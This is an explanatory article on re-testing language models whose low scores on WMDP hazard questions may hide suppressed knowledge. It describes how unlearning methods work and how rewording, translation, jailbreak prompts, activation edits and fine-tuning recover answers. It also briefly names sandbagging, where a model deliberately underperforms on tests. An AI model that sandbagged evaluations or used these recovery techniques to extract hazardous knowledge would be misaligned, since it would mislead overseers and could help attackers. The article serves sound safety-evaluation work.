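# Re-testing language models that score low on hazard questions: rewording, translation, open-ended answers and jailbreak prompts

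## Why can a model score low on hazard questions and still know the answers?

Hazard questions test for knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers use them to measure how much of this knowledge large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have learned from their training text. A high score is a warning, but a low score is harder to interpret because a model can know an answer and still fail to give it when asked in the standard way. Evaluators check for this problem, called suppression, with a re-test, in which they ask the same questions in a different form to see whether the model now gives the missing answers.

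Much of the public research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions released with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The set has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options and one right answer, so random guessing scores 25%, the chance level.

Printing real weapons knowledge in a public test would have defeated its purpose, so the questions cover material close to the dangerous part: a precursor of it, a neighbouring topic, or a single component. Academics and technical consultants wrote them after working out how an attacker might proceed. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed those that reviewers flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B,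 a small open model, scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before and after training meant to erase the subject. For biology, and for that one model, the public questions seem to be a good proxy for the sensitive ones.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning to combine scattered facts into a plan, but that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". The second inference assumes that a model that has the knowledge will give the right answer. This is reasonable for an ordinary model, but it can't be taken for granted when a model has been trained to do badly on the subjects being tested, and WMDP is used as a target for such training as well as a measure of knowledge. Later in the same paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might keep hazardous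 knowledge and refuse to answer.

### Five causes of a low score

The model may never have learned the facts. Small models know less, and a developer can remove dangerous text from the data before training. Zephyr-7B scored 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions before anyone had altered it, roughly what a model would get if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. An evaluator who has the original model, from before any training to hide or remove knowledge, can distinguish this cause from the others, because the original's score is the most a re-test could recover.

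A model that knows the answers may score low because it has been trained to refuse questions on the subject. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on hazardous biology, and its WMDP biology score fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, which is near chance. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so that a written refusal would not count as a wrong answer. The score still fell, probably because their training examples marked the correct option as the reply to avoid.

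A low score can also come from broken output. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest, and unlearned models often stop writing sensibly when the subject comes up. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports an unlearned version of Zephyr-7B that got only 18.5% of the WMDP biology questions right, well below the score expected from guessing. Of the replies that contained a usable answer, 68.9% were correct, slightly more than the original model's 66.5%. These figures imply that the model gave a usable answer to only about 27% of the questions. Those may have been the easier ones, so the 68.9% may not hold for the rest, but 18.5% is still a poor measure of what the model knew.

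A model can also score low because a filter outside it blocks the question or replaces the reply. The model itself is unchanged. Filters can be hard to distinguish from unlearning. A method named Embedding-Corrupted Prompts puts a small detector in front of the model and adds noise to the input whenever the detector finds a forbidden subject. It does very well as unlearning if judged only by WMDP scores. Łucki and colleagues don't count it as unlearning because, they argue, the knowledge is still in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adding noise is only a disguised refusal.

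Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to detect than a refusal because a deliberately wrong multiple-choice answer looks the same as a real mistake.

These causes can combine. A commercial chatbot may have both refusal training and a filter, and may also lack the knowledge to answer some of the questions.

### How RMU unlearns

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues released alongside WMDP, and it shows well how a score can collapse while knowledge stays put. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word) each layer hands the next one a long list of numbers, the activations. RMU trains the model to spoil those numbers at one layer when the text is hazardous, and to leave them alone otherwise. The procedure runs as follows:

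1. Collect two bodies of text. For biology, the hazardous text consists of the research papers from which the WMDP questions came; for cybersecurity it comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harmless text is from Wikipedia.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose a layer (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B), and draw one random direction in the space of activations. This direction stays fixed for the whole run.
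3. On hazardous text, adjust the weights so that the activations at the chosen layer move towards the random direction, scaled to a set length.
4. On harmless text, adjust the weights so that the activations stay close to those of the frozen copy.
5. Repeat for a few hundred batches, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

Training carries out the two adjustments together by minimising a single loss:

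$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity to minimise and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts. $D_{\text{forget}}$ and $D_{\text{retain}}$ are the hazardous and harmless collections, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from them, $L_f$ and $L_r$ are their lengths in tokens, and $t$ is a single token. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ are the activations for that token at the chosen layer, in the model being trained and in the frozen copy. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the random direction and has length one, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. The double bars with the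 small 2s mean squared distance. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$.

The random direction has no meaning. Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, whichever way they pointed, after an earlier version of the method had steered them towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Later layers cannot process such inputs properly. Łucki and colleagues describe the result as something like a switch, highly sensitive to keywords, that distorts the model's internal signals for every token after a hazardous concept in the prompt.

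RMU works by the usual measures. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazard questions from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. Accuracy on the chemistry questions, which they had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only one point, to 57.1%. But on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary academic ones, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

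It is unclear whether RMU removes any knowledge from the model. Neither term of its loss depends on whether an answer is right or wrong. RMU updates weights in only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so whatever the other 29 stored is still there. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". But they also tested the model with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option directly from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than mask the information.

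Łucki and colleagues, however, found strong evidence that the RMU model still had the answers. They compared the layer outputs of the original and RMU models on hazardous questions, took the average difference at each layer as a direction, and removed that direction while the RMU model ran, without changing any weights. Its biology score rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, level with the original's 64.4%. A single average direction per layer holds far too little information to supply the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must already have been in the weights. The failed probes are consistent with this if they were reading a signal that RMU had already swamped with noise.

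*SHRED*, a 2026 unlearning paper, checks how many correct WMDP answers share at least one long keyword with the text that researchers use for unlearning. For cybersecurity the figure is 46.1%, and many of those matches are coincidences. The check is crude, since an answer made up of short words or numbers cannot match. But if much of the tested knowledge came from other text, a method that lowers the whole cybersecurity score to near chance has probably done something broader than delete what the unlearning texts taught.

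### Other ways to lower the score

Four more methods recur in re-tests.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) describes LLMU, a method that raises the model's prediction error on unwanted text (gradient ascent). It also trains the model towards random replies and keeps its behaviour on normal text close to the original's. Yao and colleagues aim to stop bad output rather than teach good output, so they count nonsense or blank replies as a success.

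Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and trains a model to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference model. For their refusal training, Łucki and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP texts. The preferred reply to each question was one of 80 stock refusals, and the rejected reply was the correct option.

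*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives a method of the same name (NPO) from DPO. NPO keeps only the rejected replies and trains the model to make them less probable than they are under the reference model. The training pressure on a reply weakens once it becomes improbable, so the model deteriorates far more slowly than under plain gradient ascent, where the pressure doesn't weaken and the output soon turns to gibberish.

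*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). ELM compares the model's word probabilities for a hazardous text when the writer is labelled an expert and when the writer is labelled a novice, then trains the model to shift towards the novice probabilities. Other terms in the training objective preserve the model's behaviour on unrelated text and, in smaller models, keep its writing on the erased subject fluent.

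ELM and RMU differ more in the text their models produce than in their scores. On Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues measured nearly equal WMDP biology scores, 29.7% for ELM and 30.5% for RMU. They also had a second language model rate how unnatural the generated text was. The original model's text scored 6.0 (lower is better), ELM's 10.9 and RMU's 24.8. An evaluator who reads the replies would therefore notice RMU's damage quickly but might miss ELM's.

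Gradient ascent does not undo training, although it appears to run training in reverse. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that what a model learns depends on the path its training took, and that a few steps of gradient ascent from the end point do not retrace that path. Yao and colleagues found that after about 200 batches of gradient ascent, their model still gave harmful replies, even though its prediction error on their harmful examples had risen above 60, which looked like thorough forgetting. The model stopped giving harmful replies only after about 1,000 batches, and then it printed blanks.

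NPO may remove more knowledge than the other methods. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions from the activations as they had done with RMU, the NPO model recovered to 45.1% on biology and the refusal-trained DPO model to 50.7%, both well below the original model's score. They take NPO's resistance to this and other attacks as a sign that some knowledge may be gone. The attacks may also have failed to recover knowledge that was still there.

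### Why the cause matters

WMDP accuracy is still a standard measure in 2026, but researchers interpret it in two ways. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats a lower score as a sign that the model is less able to recall the tested material. *ICCU* (2026) uses the benchmark to measure whether a model can be kept from disclosing that material. The score is the same under either interpretation, but the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to release a model.

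Li and colleagues recommend that a company use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model just before offering it to the public. They argue that a user who gets past the model's refusals will then still be unable to get that knowledge from it. This holds only if the knowledge is gone. If the low score comes from suppression, a company that relaxes its other safeguards because of that score loses the protection it was actually relying on.

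The risk also depends on what the company releases. A filter on the company's servers doesn't protect published weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Li and colleagues applied RMU to a close relative of Zephyr-7B, then restored its cybersecurity score by training it further on the cybersecurity texts. They state that RMU does not reduce the risk from open models. Such training would also teach the facts to a model that had never learned them. But Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU model's biology score back up to 61.6% with ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material.

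Most users have no access to the model's weights and can only type prompts, but that may be enough to get the answers. Outside a test, users don't have to follow a fixed template with four answer options, and someone who asks in their own words or language may get past the suppression without knowing it was there.

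## How is a re-test carried out and scored?

The method grew out of an attempt to make a language model forget Harry Potter. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich took text about the books, replaced names and other details particular to the series with generic words, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open chat model from Meta, on the result. They doubted that fixed tests could settle whether the knowledge was gone. They argued that checking an unlearned model is adversarial work much like jailbreaking, and they released theirs so that other people could try to get the knowledge out.

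*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 17 earlier papers on unlearning and found none that had tested models in another language or with a jailbreak prompt.

The re-test started with Eldan and Russinovich's measure, Familiarity. The model continues a passage set in Harry Potter's world, and GPT-4 grades the continuation. A name or detail unique to the books gets one point, a detail typical of fantasy gets a fifth of a point, and anything else gets nothing. Familiarity is the average over all passages. The unlearned model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original model's score.

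Four of the eight tests tried to push that number back up:

- GPT-4 translated the passages into Spanish and Russian. Both models scored far lower than in English, and the unlearned one stayed behind. The original did so badly in these languages that the test had little to recover.
- Two jailbreak prompts, adapted from ones that had worked on Llama-2 models, raised the unlearned model's score modestly.
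- A summary of the series, or the opening lines of the first book, placed before the passage also raised it.
- Further training on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, brought the unlearned model close to the original's starting score. Some of that may be new learning.

Two more tests replaced Familiarity with 1,239 trivia questions, and the apparent forgetting almost vanished. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions. On two-option questions, the gap between the models shrank considerably, and on the easy ones, linear probes recovered the right answer equally well from both models' activations. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the tests differ because a high Familiarity score requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the unlearning method had trained the model to avoid, whereas the model can pick A or B without using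 them.

The last two tests assessed the quality of the unlearning. In the first, telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing of Harry Potter lowered its Familiarity, though less than unlearning had. In the second, the unlearned model also did worse than the original on related subjects such as English mythology.

Several of the same researchers later used Eldan and Russinovich's method to train new copies and repeated some of the tests. The table gives the Familiarity scores from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The last column is calculated from the other two.

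| Form of the prompt | Original model | Unlearned model | Unlearned as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.533 | 0.044 | 8% |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 6% |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.463 | 0.059 | 13% |
| Summary of the series first | 0.575 | 0.071 | 12% |
| Passage from the books first | 0.705 | 0.037 | 5% |

No change of prompt recovered much of the unlearned model's lost score. The original model's score also varied with the prompt, from 0.463 to 0.705, so an evaluator who re-tested only the unlearned model would not know how much of any change came from the prompt itself.

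### The steps

A re-test of hazard questions follows the same logic:

1. Score both models on the unchanged questions. The evaluator asks the original model and the low-scoring model the same questions in the same template. It pays to save every full reply and, where the system provides them, the probabilities of the four option letters, because some scoring rules need them.
2. Change the questions and keep their meaning. Typical changes are a translation, a rewrite as a dialogue or poem, everyday words in place of technical ones, or irrelevant text in front. Another language model usually does the writing. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, used Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the dialogues, they instructed it to keep every detail of the question and leave out the answer and the options.
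3. Check the rewrites for lost conditions, added hints and questions that no longer make sense.
4. Ask both models again, with everything else as it was.
5. Make the same changes to harmless questions and put those to both models too.

Even a small change of form can break a question, so rewrites need careful checking. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, removed the answer options from all 3,668 WMDP questions and had to reword 830 of them, because a phrase such as "which of the following" makes no sense without a list. Rewriting a question as a poem or in plain language leaves far more room for error. People who know the subject can compare a sample of rewrites with the source questions. Running the original model on the rewrites takes less work and checks the whole set. If its accuracy holds up, the rewrites probably have the same meaning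 as the source questions, but a drop may mean that the rewrites are faulty or that the model is weak in the new language or style.

Keeping everything else the same includes keeping the instruction on how to reply. Epifantsev and colleagues looked at questions that Llama-3.1-8B, another small Meta model, usually refused when it had to write out an answer. When the prompt listed the four options but gave no instruction on format, the probability that the model's reply would open like a refusal was about 50%. Adding an instruction to give only a letter cut this to about 5%. If they had also reworded the questions, the drop might have been attributed to the rewording.

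Harmless questions serve as a control because rewording can change scores for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge. In the multilingual unlearning experiments in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), rewording shifted scores by up to 20.7 points on facts the models were supposed to keep, and by at most 3.7 points on facts they were supposed to forget. A 20-point rise on hazard questions would look like a major recovery of hidden knowledge.

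The control can expose two mistakes. If a rewrite raises the low-scoring model's accuracy by ten points on both hazard and history questions, it has probably made questions easier to answer in general. If accuracy stays flat on the hazard questions but falls sharply on the history questions, the rewrite damages the model's answers in general, so the model's failure on the hazard questions is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Published re-tests often include only part of this control. Jang and colleagues report results on 100 general-knowledge questions in their usual wording, which shows that a model still works but not how the rewrites affect it.

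### Three ways to count an unusable answer

Unlearned models often reply with gibberish instead of a letter, and refusal-trained models decline to answer, so the evaluator has to decide how to score these replies. The answer rate $r$ is the share of questions to which the model gives a usable answer, and the accuracy when answered $a$ is the share of those answers that are correct.

An evaluator can count every unusable answer as wrong:

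$$S_{\text{wrong}} = r \times a$$

or treat it as a blind guess among four options, which would be right a quarter of the time:

$$S_{\text{guess}} = r \times a + 0.25 \times (1 - r)$$

or ignore the written reply and take whichever option letter the model considers most probable:

$$S_{\text{letter}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_i(k) = y_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i(k)$ is the probability the model assigns to letter $k$ as its next token on question $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct letter. The bracket equals 1 when the correct letter is the most probable of the four and 0 otherwise.

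Suppose a hypothetical model answers 4% of the questions and gets half of those right. Counting unusable answers as wrong gives a score of 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%, which makes the model look far worse than random guessing. Counting them as guesses adds 0.25 × 0.96, or 24 points, for a total of 26%, which makes it look like the model is guessing. But 4% of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions is about 51 questions, and a guesser would almost never get half of those right, so the model evidently has some of the relevant knowledge. Neither combined score shows this, so a good re-test reports the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those answers separately.

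Now suppose that a rewrite makes the invented model answer 80% of the questions, but it is guessing, so only a quarter of its answers are correct. If unusable answers count as wrong, its score rises from 2% to 20%, which looks like a large recovery. If they count as guesses, its score falls from 26% to 25%.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong so that a model can't improve its accuracy by skipping hard questions. On a hazard test, where a low score suggests safety, the same rule can make a model look safe because it produced gibberish.

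The guess rule removes that reward, but it assumes that the model knows nothing about the questions it failed to answer. This assumption was about right for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an unlearned model that Jang and colleagues tested on the unchanged biology questions. The model gave usable answers to 36.9% of the questions, and 38.7% of those answers were correct. Its score was therefore 14.3% with unusable answers counted as wrong and 30.1% with them counted as guesses. The letter rule gave 30.2%. On the questions without a usable answer, the most probable letter was correct 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would give, so the letter probabilities gave no sign that the model knew the missing answers.

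The assumption is much less safe for a model that refuses. When Epifantsev and colleagues told two chat models to reply with a letter, the models did about as well on questions they tended to refuse in open form as on the others. Counting those refusals as guesses would have understated the models' knowledge. Łucki and colleagues used the letter rule to avoid this problem.

The letter rule also has weaknesses. It needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It does not measure the text users see, and a model may slightly favour the right letter but still write nonsense. Training can also distort the letter probabilities, as it probably did in Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model, so a chance-level score under this rule does not rule out suppression.

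### The recovered share

A rise from 30% to 45% means more for a model that once scored 50% than for one that once scored 90%. The recovered share puts re-tests on a common scale:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_{\text{re-test}} - 25\%}{S_{\text{original}} - 25\%}$$

Both scores must come from the same scoring rule. A value of 0 means the low-scoring model does no better than chance on the re-test, and a value of 1 means it matches the original. Jang and colleagues similarly subtract chance when they plot their results, so 25% becomes zero.

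The formula suits the guess rule and the letter rule because a model with no knowledge scores about 25% under both. It is misleading when unusable answers count as wrong, since a model that gives no usable answers then scores 0%. If the original scored 64.4%, the invented model's 2% gives a recovered share of about −58%. A rewrite that only made the model guess would raise that share to zero.

A model may show some of its knowledge even before a re-test. Łucki and colleagues' RMU model scored 29.9% on the standard biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, its share of the original's score was already 12%. A re-test that ended at a share of 20% would therefore have recovered only 8 percentage points. Evaluators should also calculate the share for the unchanged questions and subtract it from the re-test share.

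The recovered share also depends on which of the original model's scores is used for comparison. For example, translation might lower the original model's accuracy from 65% to 45%, while the low-scoring model gets 40% on the translated questions. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the recovered share is 15/40, or 38%, of the original's English score and 15/20, or 75%, of its translated score. The lower figure describes how much of the original's accuracy a user can get back by translating. The higher figure is better evidence of suppression because it compares both models on the translated questions.

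The share also becomes unstable when the original model scored only a little above chance. Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score was only 19 points above chance, so a one-point error shifts the share by about 5 percentage points.

Other researchers use variants of this measure. When Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) test facts they have taught a model, they replace the 25% with the score of a model that never learned those facts (*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*). The jailbreak tax measures loss instead of recovery, as the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak prompt is used to get the answers.

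### Why the best of many rewrites looks too good

Rewrites take little effort, so evaluators try many of them. Doshi and Stickland ran about 40 variants and reported only the most successful one for each model. The maximum matters because someone who wants a dangerous answer needs only one wording that works, but the highest of 40 scores is partly due to chance.

Taking the best score from many rewrites can make a model that only guesses appear to recover knowledge. Guessing on 1,273 questions gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 1.2 points. If 40 rewrites each gave an independent set of guesses, the best would be expected to score about 27.6%. Against an original score of 64.4%, that is a recovered share of 7%. On the 408 chemistry questions, where Zephyr-7B scores 45.8%, the best of 40 would be expected to score about 29.6%, a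 recovered share of 22%. Real rewrites share the same underlying questions, so their chance deviations are correlated and the true inflation is smaller.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and several groups measured it in language model tests in 2026. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied public rankings of models. They picked the top model on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Over 200 random splits, the two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the choice of prompts, with 11 models on mathematics and law questions. Their averages imply that scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to choose it gave a result 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than choosing prompts on some of the questions and testing them on the rest. In experiments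 reported in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the excess was about as large as random noise in the scores would predict.

The remedy is to split the questions randomly in half, try every rewrite on one half, and report only the best rewrite's score on the other, held-out half. A rewrite that draws out knowledge the model has will score about as well there, but one that did well by luck will drop towards its true level. Choosing a rewrite and measuring it on the same questions biases the score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the held-out half is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the questions during the search.

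Holding questions out makes the score noisier because fewer questions are left to score. In the self-improvement experiments, a held-out set of 600 questions left a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points on each measured gain. An evaluator can recover some precision by repeating the split many times and averaging the results, as Xu and colleagues did. The set used for choosing can also be very small if the search needs few examples. Łucki and colleagues tuned one of their attacks on six WMDP questions. Including all six in the final score could change it by at most half a point out of 100.

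The bias is far worse when an evaluator counts a question as recovered if the model answers any rewrite correctly. A model that knows nothing and guesses independently on ten rewrites of a four-choice question will pick the correct option at least once 94% of the time. The automated search in *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses this kind of count, the share of queries for which it draws out at least one correct reference to the books. That is more defensible for free text, where a blind guess rarely produces a character's name. For four-choice questions, it is safer to count the share for which the model picks the correct letter on most rewrites.

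## Does rewording the questions bring the answers back?

Rewording brings back many of the missing answers under some unlearning methods and hardly any under others. The published gains tend to overstate the effect, because rewording may lead an unlearned model to answer more questions without recovering any knowledge.

Doshi and Stickland reported the most striking gain, 1,750%. They applied two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, to each of two small open chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They left out LLMU's training towards random replies, which suits question-and-answer data better than running text.

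Both methods gave erratic results, so the pair tried about ten training runs for each combination. They stopped when a saved version of the model scored under 20% on the target questions while keeping at least 50% on MMLU and a score of 5 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot follows instructions. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, they used Li and colleagues' published model. The pair counted unusable answers as wrong, so a model would normally score below 20% only by leaving many questions unanswered. The selection therefore favoured models with a low answer rate, whose scores could rise the most from any change that got them to answer.

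Each model then faced 42 changed versions of the test:

- In 17 versions, five worked examples came before the question, all from one unrelated subject such as marketing or jurisprudence.
- Eleven versions were translations of the question and its options, into languages from French to Telugu.
- The other 14 put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text in front, rewrote the question as a conversation or a poem, replaced technical terms with everyday words or with letters such as X, or combined two of these changes.

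The table gives the WMDP scores, with the best of the 42 results for each model.

| Subject and model | Method | Original model | Unlearned model | Best re-test | Reported gain | Most effective change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr | LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 37.3% | Bengali translation |
| Biology, Zephyr | RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 101% | Hindi translation |
| Biology, Llama | LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 1,150% | Hindi translation |
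| Biology, Llama | RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 97.2% | Five mathematics examples |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr | LLMU | 42.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% | None |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr | RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 127% | Five law examples |
| Cybersecurity, Llama | LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 1,750% | Farsi translation |
| Cybersecurity, Llama | RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 173% | Everyday words in question and options |

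The 1,750% increase was for Llama with LLMU on the cybersecurity questions, where translating the questions into Farsi raised the score from 1.0% to 17.8%. The rounded scores give 1,680%, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones. The percentage is so large because the starting score was almost zero, and the final score is still below what random guessing would get.

In biology the same method produced a smaller percentage gain but recovered far more of the original model's score. Llama's score rose from 3.0% to 37.4%, a little over half of the original 71.0%. This is the only one of the eight best results well above chance.

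### More answers or better answers?

Doshi and Stickland also reported the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, and dividing the score by this accuracy gives the answer rate. Dividing the gain in score by the gain in answer rate then gives a rough estimate of the share of added answers that were correct, assuming the model's results on the questions it had already answered did not change. If the model only guessed on the newly answered questions, this share should be about 25%.

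| Subject, model and method | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered | Correct among added answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr, LLMU | 27% → 76% | 68.9% → 33.3% | 14% |
| Biology, Zephyr, RMU | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% | 27% |
| Biology, Llama, LLMU | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 48% |
| Biology, Llama, RMU | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 31% |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr, RMU | 27% → 65% | 39.8% → 37.3% | 36% |
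| Cybersecurity, Llama, LLMU | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% | 47% |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, RMU | 18% → 60% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 25% |

Llama with LLMU retained knowledge that its low scores didn't reflect. In both subjects, close to half of its added answers were right, and in cybersecurity its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed level with the original model's 46.6%. So the 1,750% figure, though odd, comes from a model that could still produce many of the correct answers.

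The RMU models mostly just answered more questions. Zephyr's biology score doubled when the questions were in Hindi, but only 27% of the added answers were right. Llama's added cybersecurity answers were no better than guesses. Llama's 31% in biology is slightly better than guessing, but it comes from the best of 42 attempts. Zephyr's cybersecurity result is the exception among the RMU cases. Its 36% is well above chance, given that the original model got only about 43% right in that subject.

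Picking the best re-test by its raw score can mislead evaluators, as the Bengali result for Zephyr with LLMU shows. Translation into Bengali raised the score from 18.5% to 25.4%, so it counted as the most effective change. But accuracy when answered fell by more than half, and the 14% in the last column is only possible if the model also failed some questions it had previously got right. One of the other 41 changes may have drawn out more knowledge while producing fewer answers.

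None of these accuracies can be compared directly with the original model's, because the answered questions are not a random sample and may be the easier ones. Llama with LLMU gave a usable answer to about 39 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in English and about 756 in Farsi. A fair comparison for the Farsi result would use the original model's accuracy on the same 756 questions in Farsi.

There is a way to get a cautious estimate without knowing anything about the unanswered questions. The model got about 354 of the 756 right. If it knew $k$ of the answers and guessed the others, then

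$$k + \frac{756 - k}{4} = 354,$$

which gives $k \approx 220$. The same calculation for the original model, which got about 926 of all 1,987 right, gives about 570. The unlearned model therefore showed that it still knew the answers to something like 38% as many questions as the original. It may have known more among the 1,231 it didn't answer.

Doshi and Stickland ran a significance test on accuracy when answered and concluded that the models' answers were not random. This is good evidence that the models knew something, but weaker evidence that rewording recovered anything, because the few answers they gave to the unchanged questions were already more than 25% accurate in every case.

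The pair also tried a broader kind of unlearning. They trained the models to forget Wikipedia articles from biology categories, then tested them on ten ordinary biology and medicine subjects from MMLU. Adding five examples from an unrelated subject was the most effective change for three of the four models. Llama with LLMU rose from 11.7% to 39.6%, and about two thirds of its added answers were right, close to the original model's accuracy of 69.6%.

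RMU's suppression of answers also weakened in this experiment. Five jurisprudence examples raised Llama's score from 13.6% to 37.6%, and about half of the added answers were right. Law questions cannot have taught the model biology, so the answers must have been there already. The contrast with Llama's RMU results on WMDP suggests that the outcome depends on the training data and the particular run as well as the method. Doshi and Stickland warn that performance varied a great deal between saved versions of a model, even with identical settings, and that saving more versions might have changed their results.

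*Leak@k* (2025) more directly measured the reluctance to answer, by adding a fifth, "don't know" option to the WMDP biology questions. The original model chose this option for 12.4% of questions, the RMU model for 62.5% and a model unlearned with NPO for 94.2%. *Leak@k* treats the NPO model's behaviour, including its gibberish replies, as a sign that the knowledge is gone, but a model that had only learned to avoid the subject would also choose the fifth option.

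### Irrelevant text in front of the question

Jang and colleagues repeated most of these changes on the WMDP biology questions with Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 models. They tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, ELM and a combination of RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to make it resistant to such interference. GradDiff balances gradient ascent on hazardous text against normal training on harmless text. Representation Noising and Representation Rerouting both act on the activations, as RMU does, and PullBack & proJect is a newer method based on mathematical projections. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant to keep safeguards in place even if someone trains the published weights further. They did not test LLMU, the method with the clearest signs of hidden knowledge in Doshi and Stickland's results.

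The team scored both the written output and the letter probabilities, and trained linear probes on the activations at each layer. If the written output scored low and the letter probabilities scored high, the model would still have the answers but be writing them in a bad format.

Rewording the questions did not bring the answers back in models treated with RMU. The published Zephyr version's letter-probability score was 30.2% on the original questions and stayed between 27.4% and 33.4% across nineteen altered versions, with the highest score coming from adding Latin filler text in front. Where the model's output was unusable, its most probable letter was right 24% to 27% of the time whatever the wording, so the bad format concealed little knowledge. Neither of the two Llama versions of RMU scored above 30% on any rewrite.

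TAR also held up, with scores that started at 27% to 28% and never rose above about 31%. This may be partly because TAR damaged the models' general abilities, since a model that does badly on everything will also do badly when re-tested on hazard questions. The two TAR models scored 47% and 50% on a 100-question version of MMLU, lower than the models they came from. The same doubt applies more strongly to Representation Noising, which left its model with a general score of only 37%.

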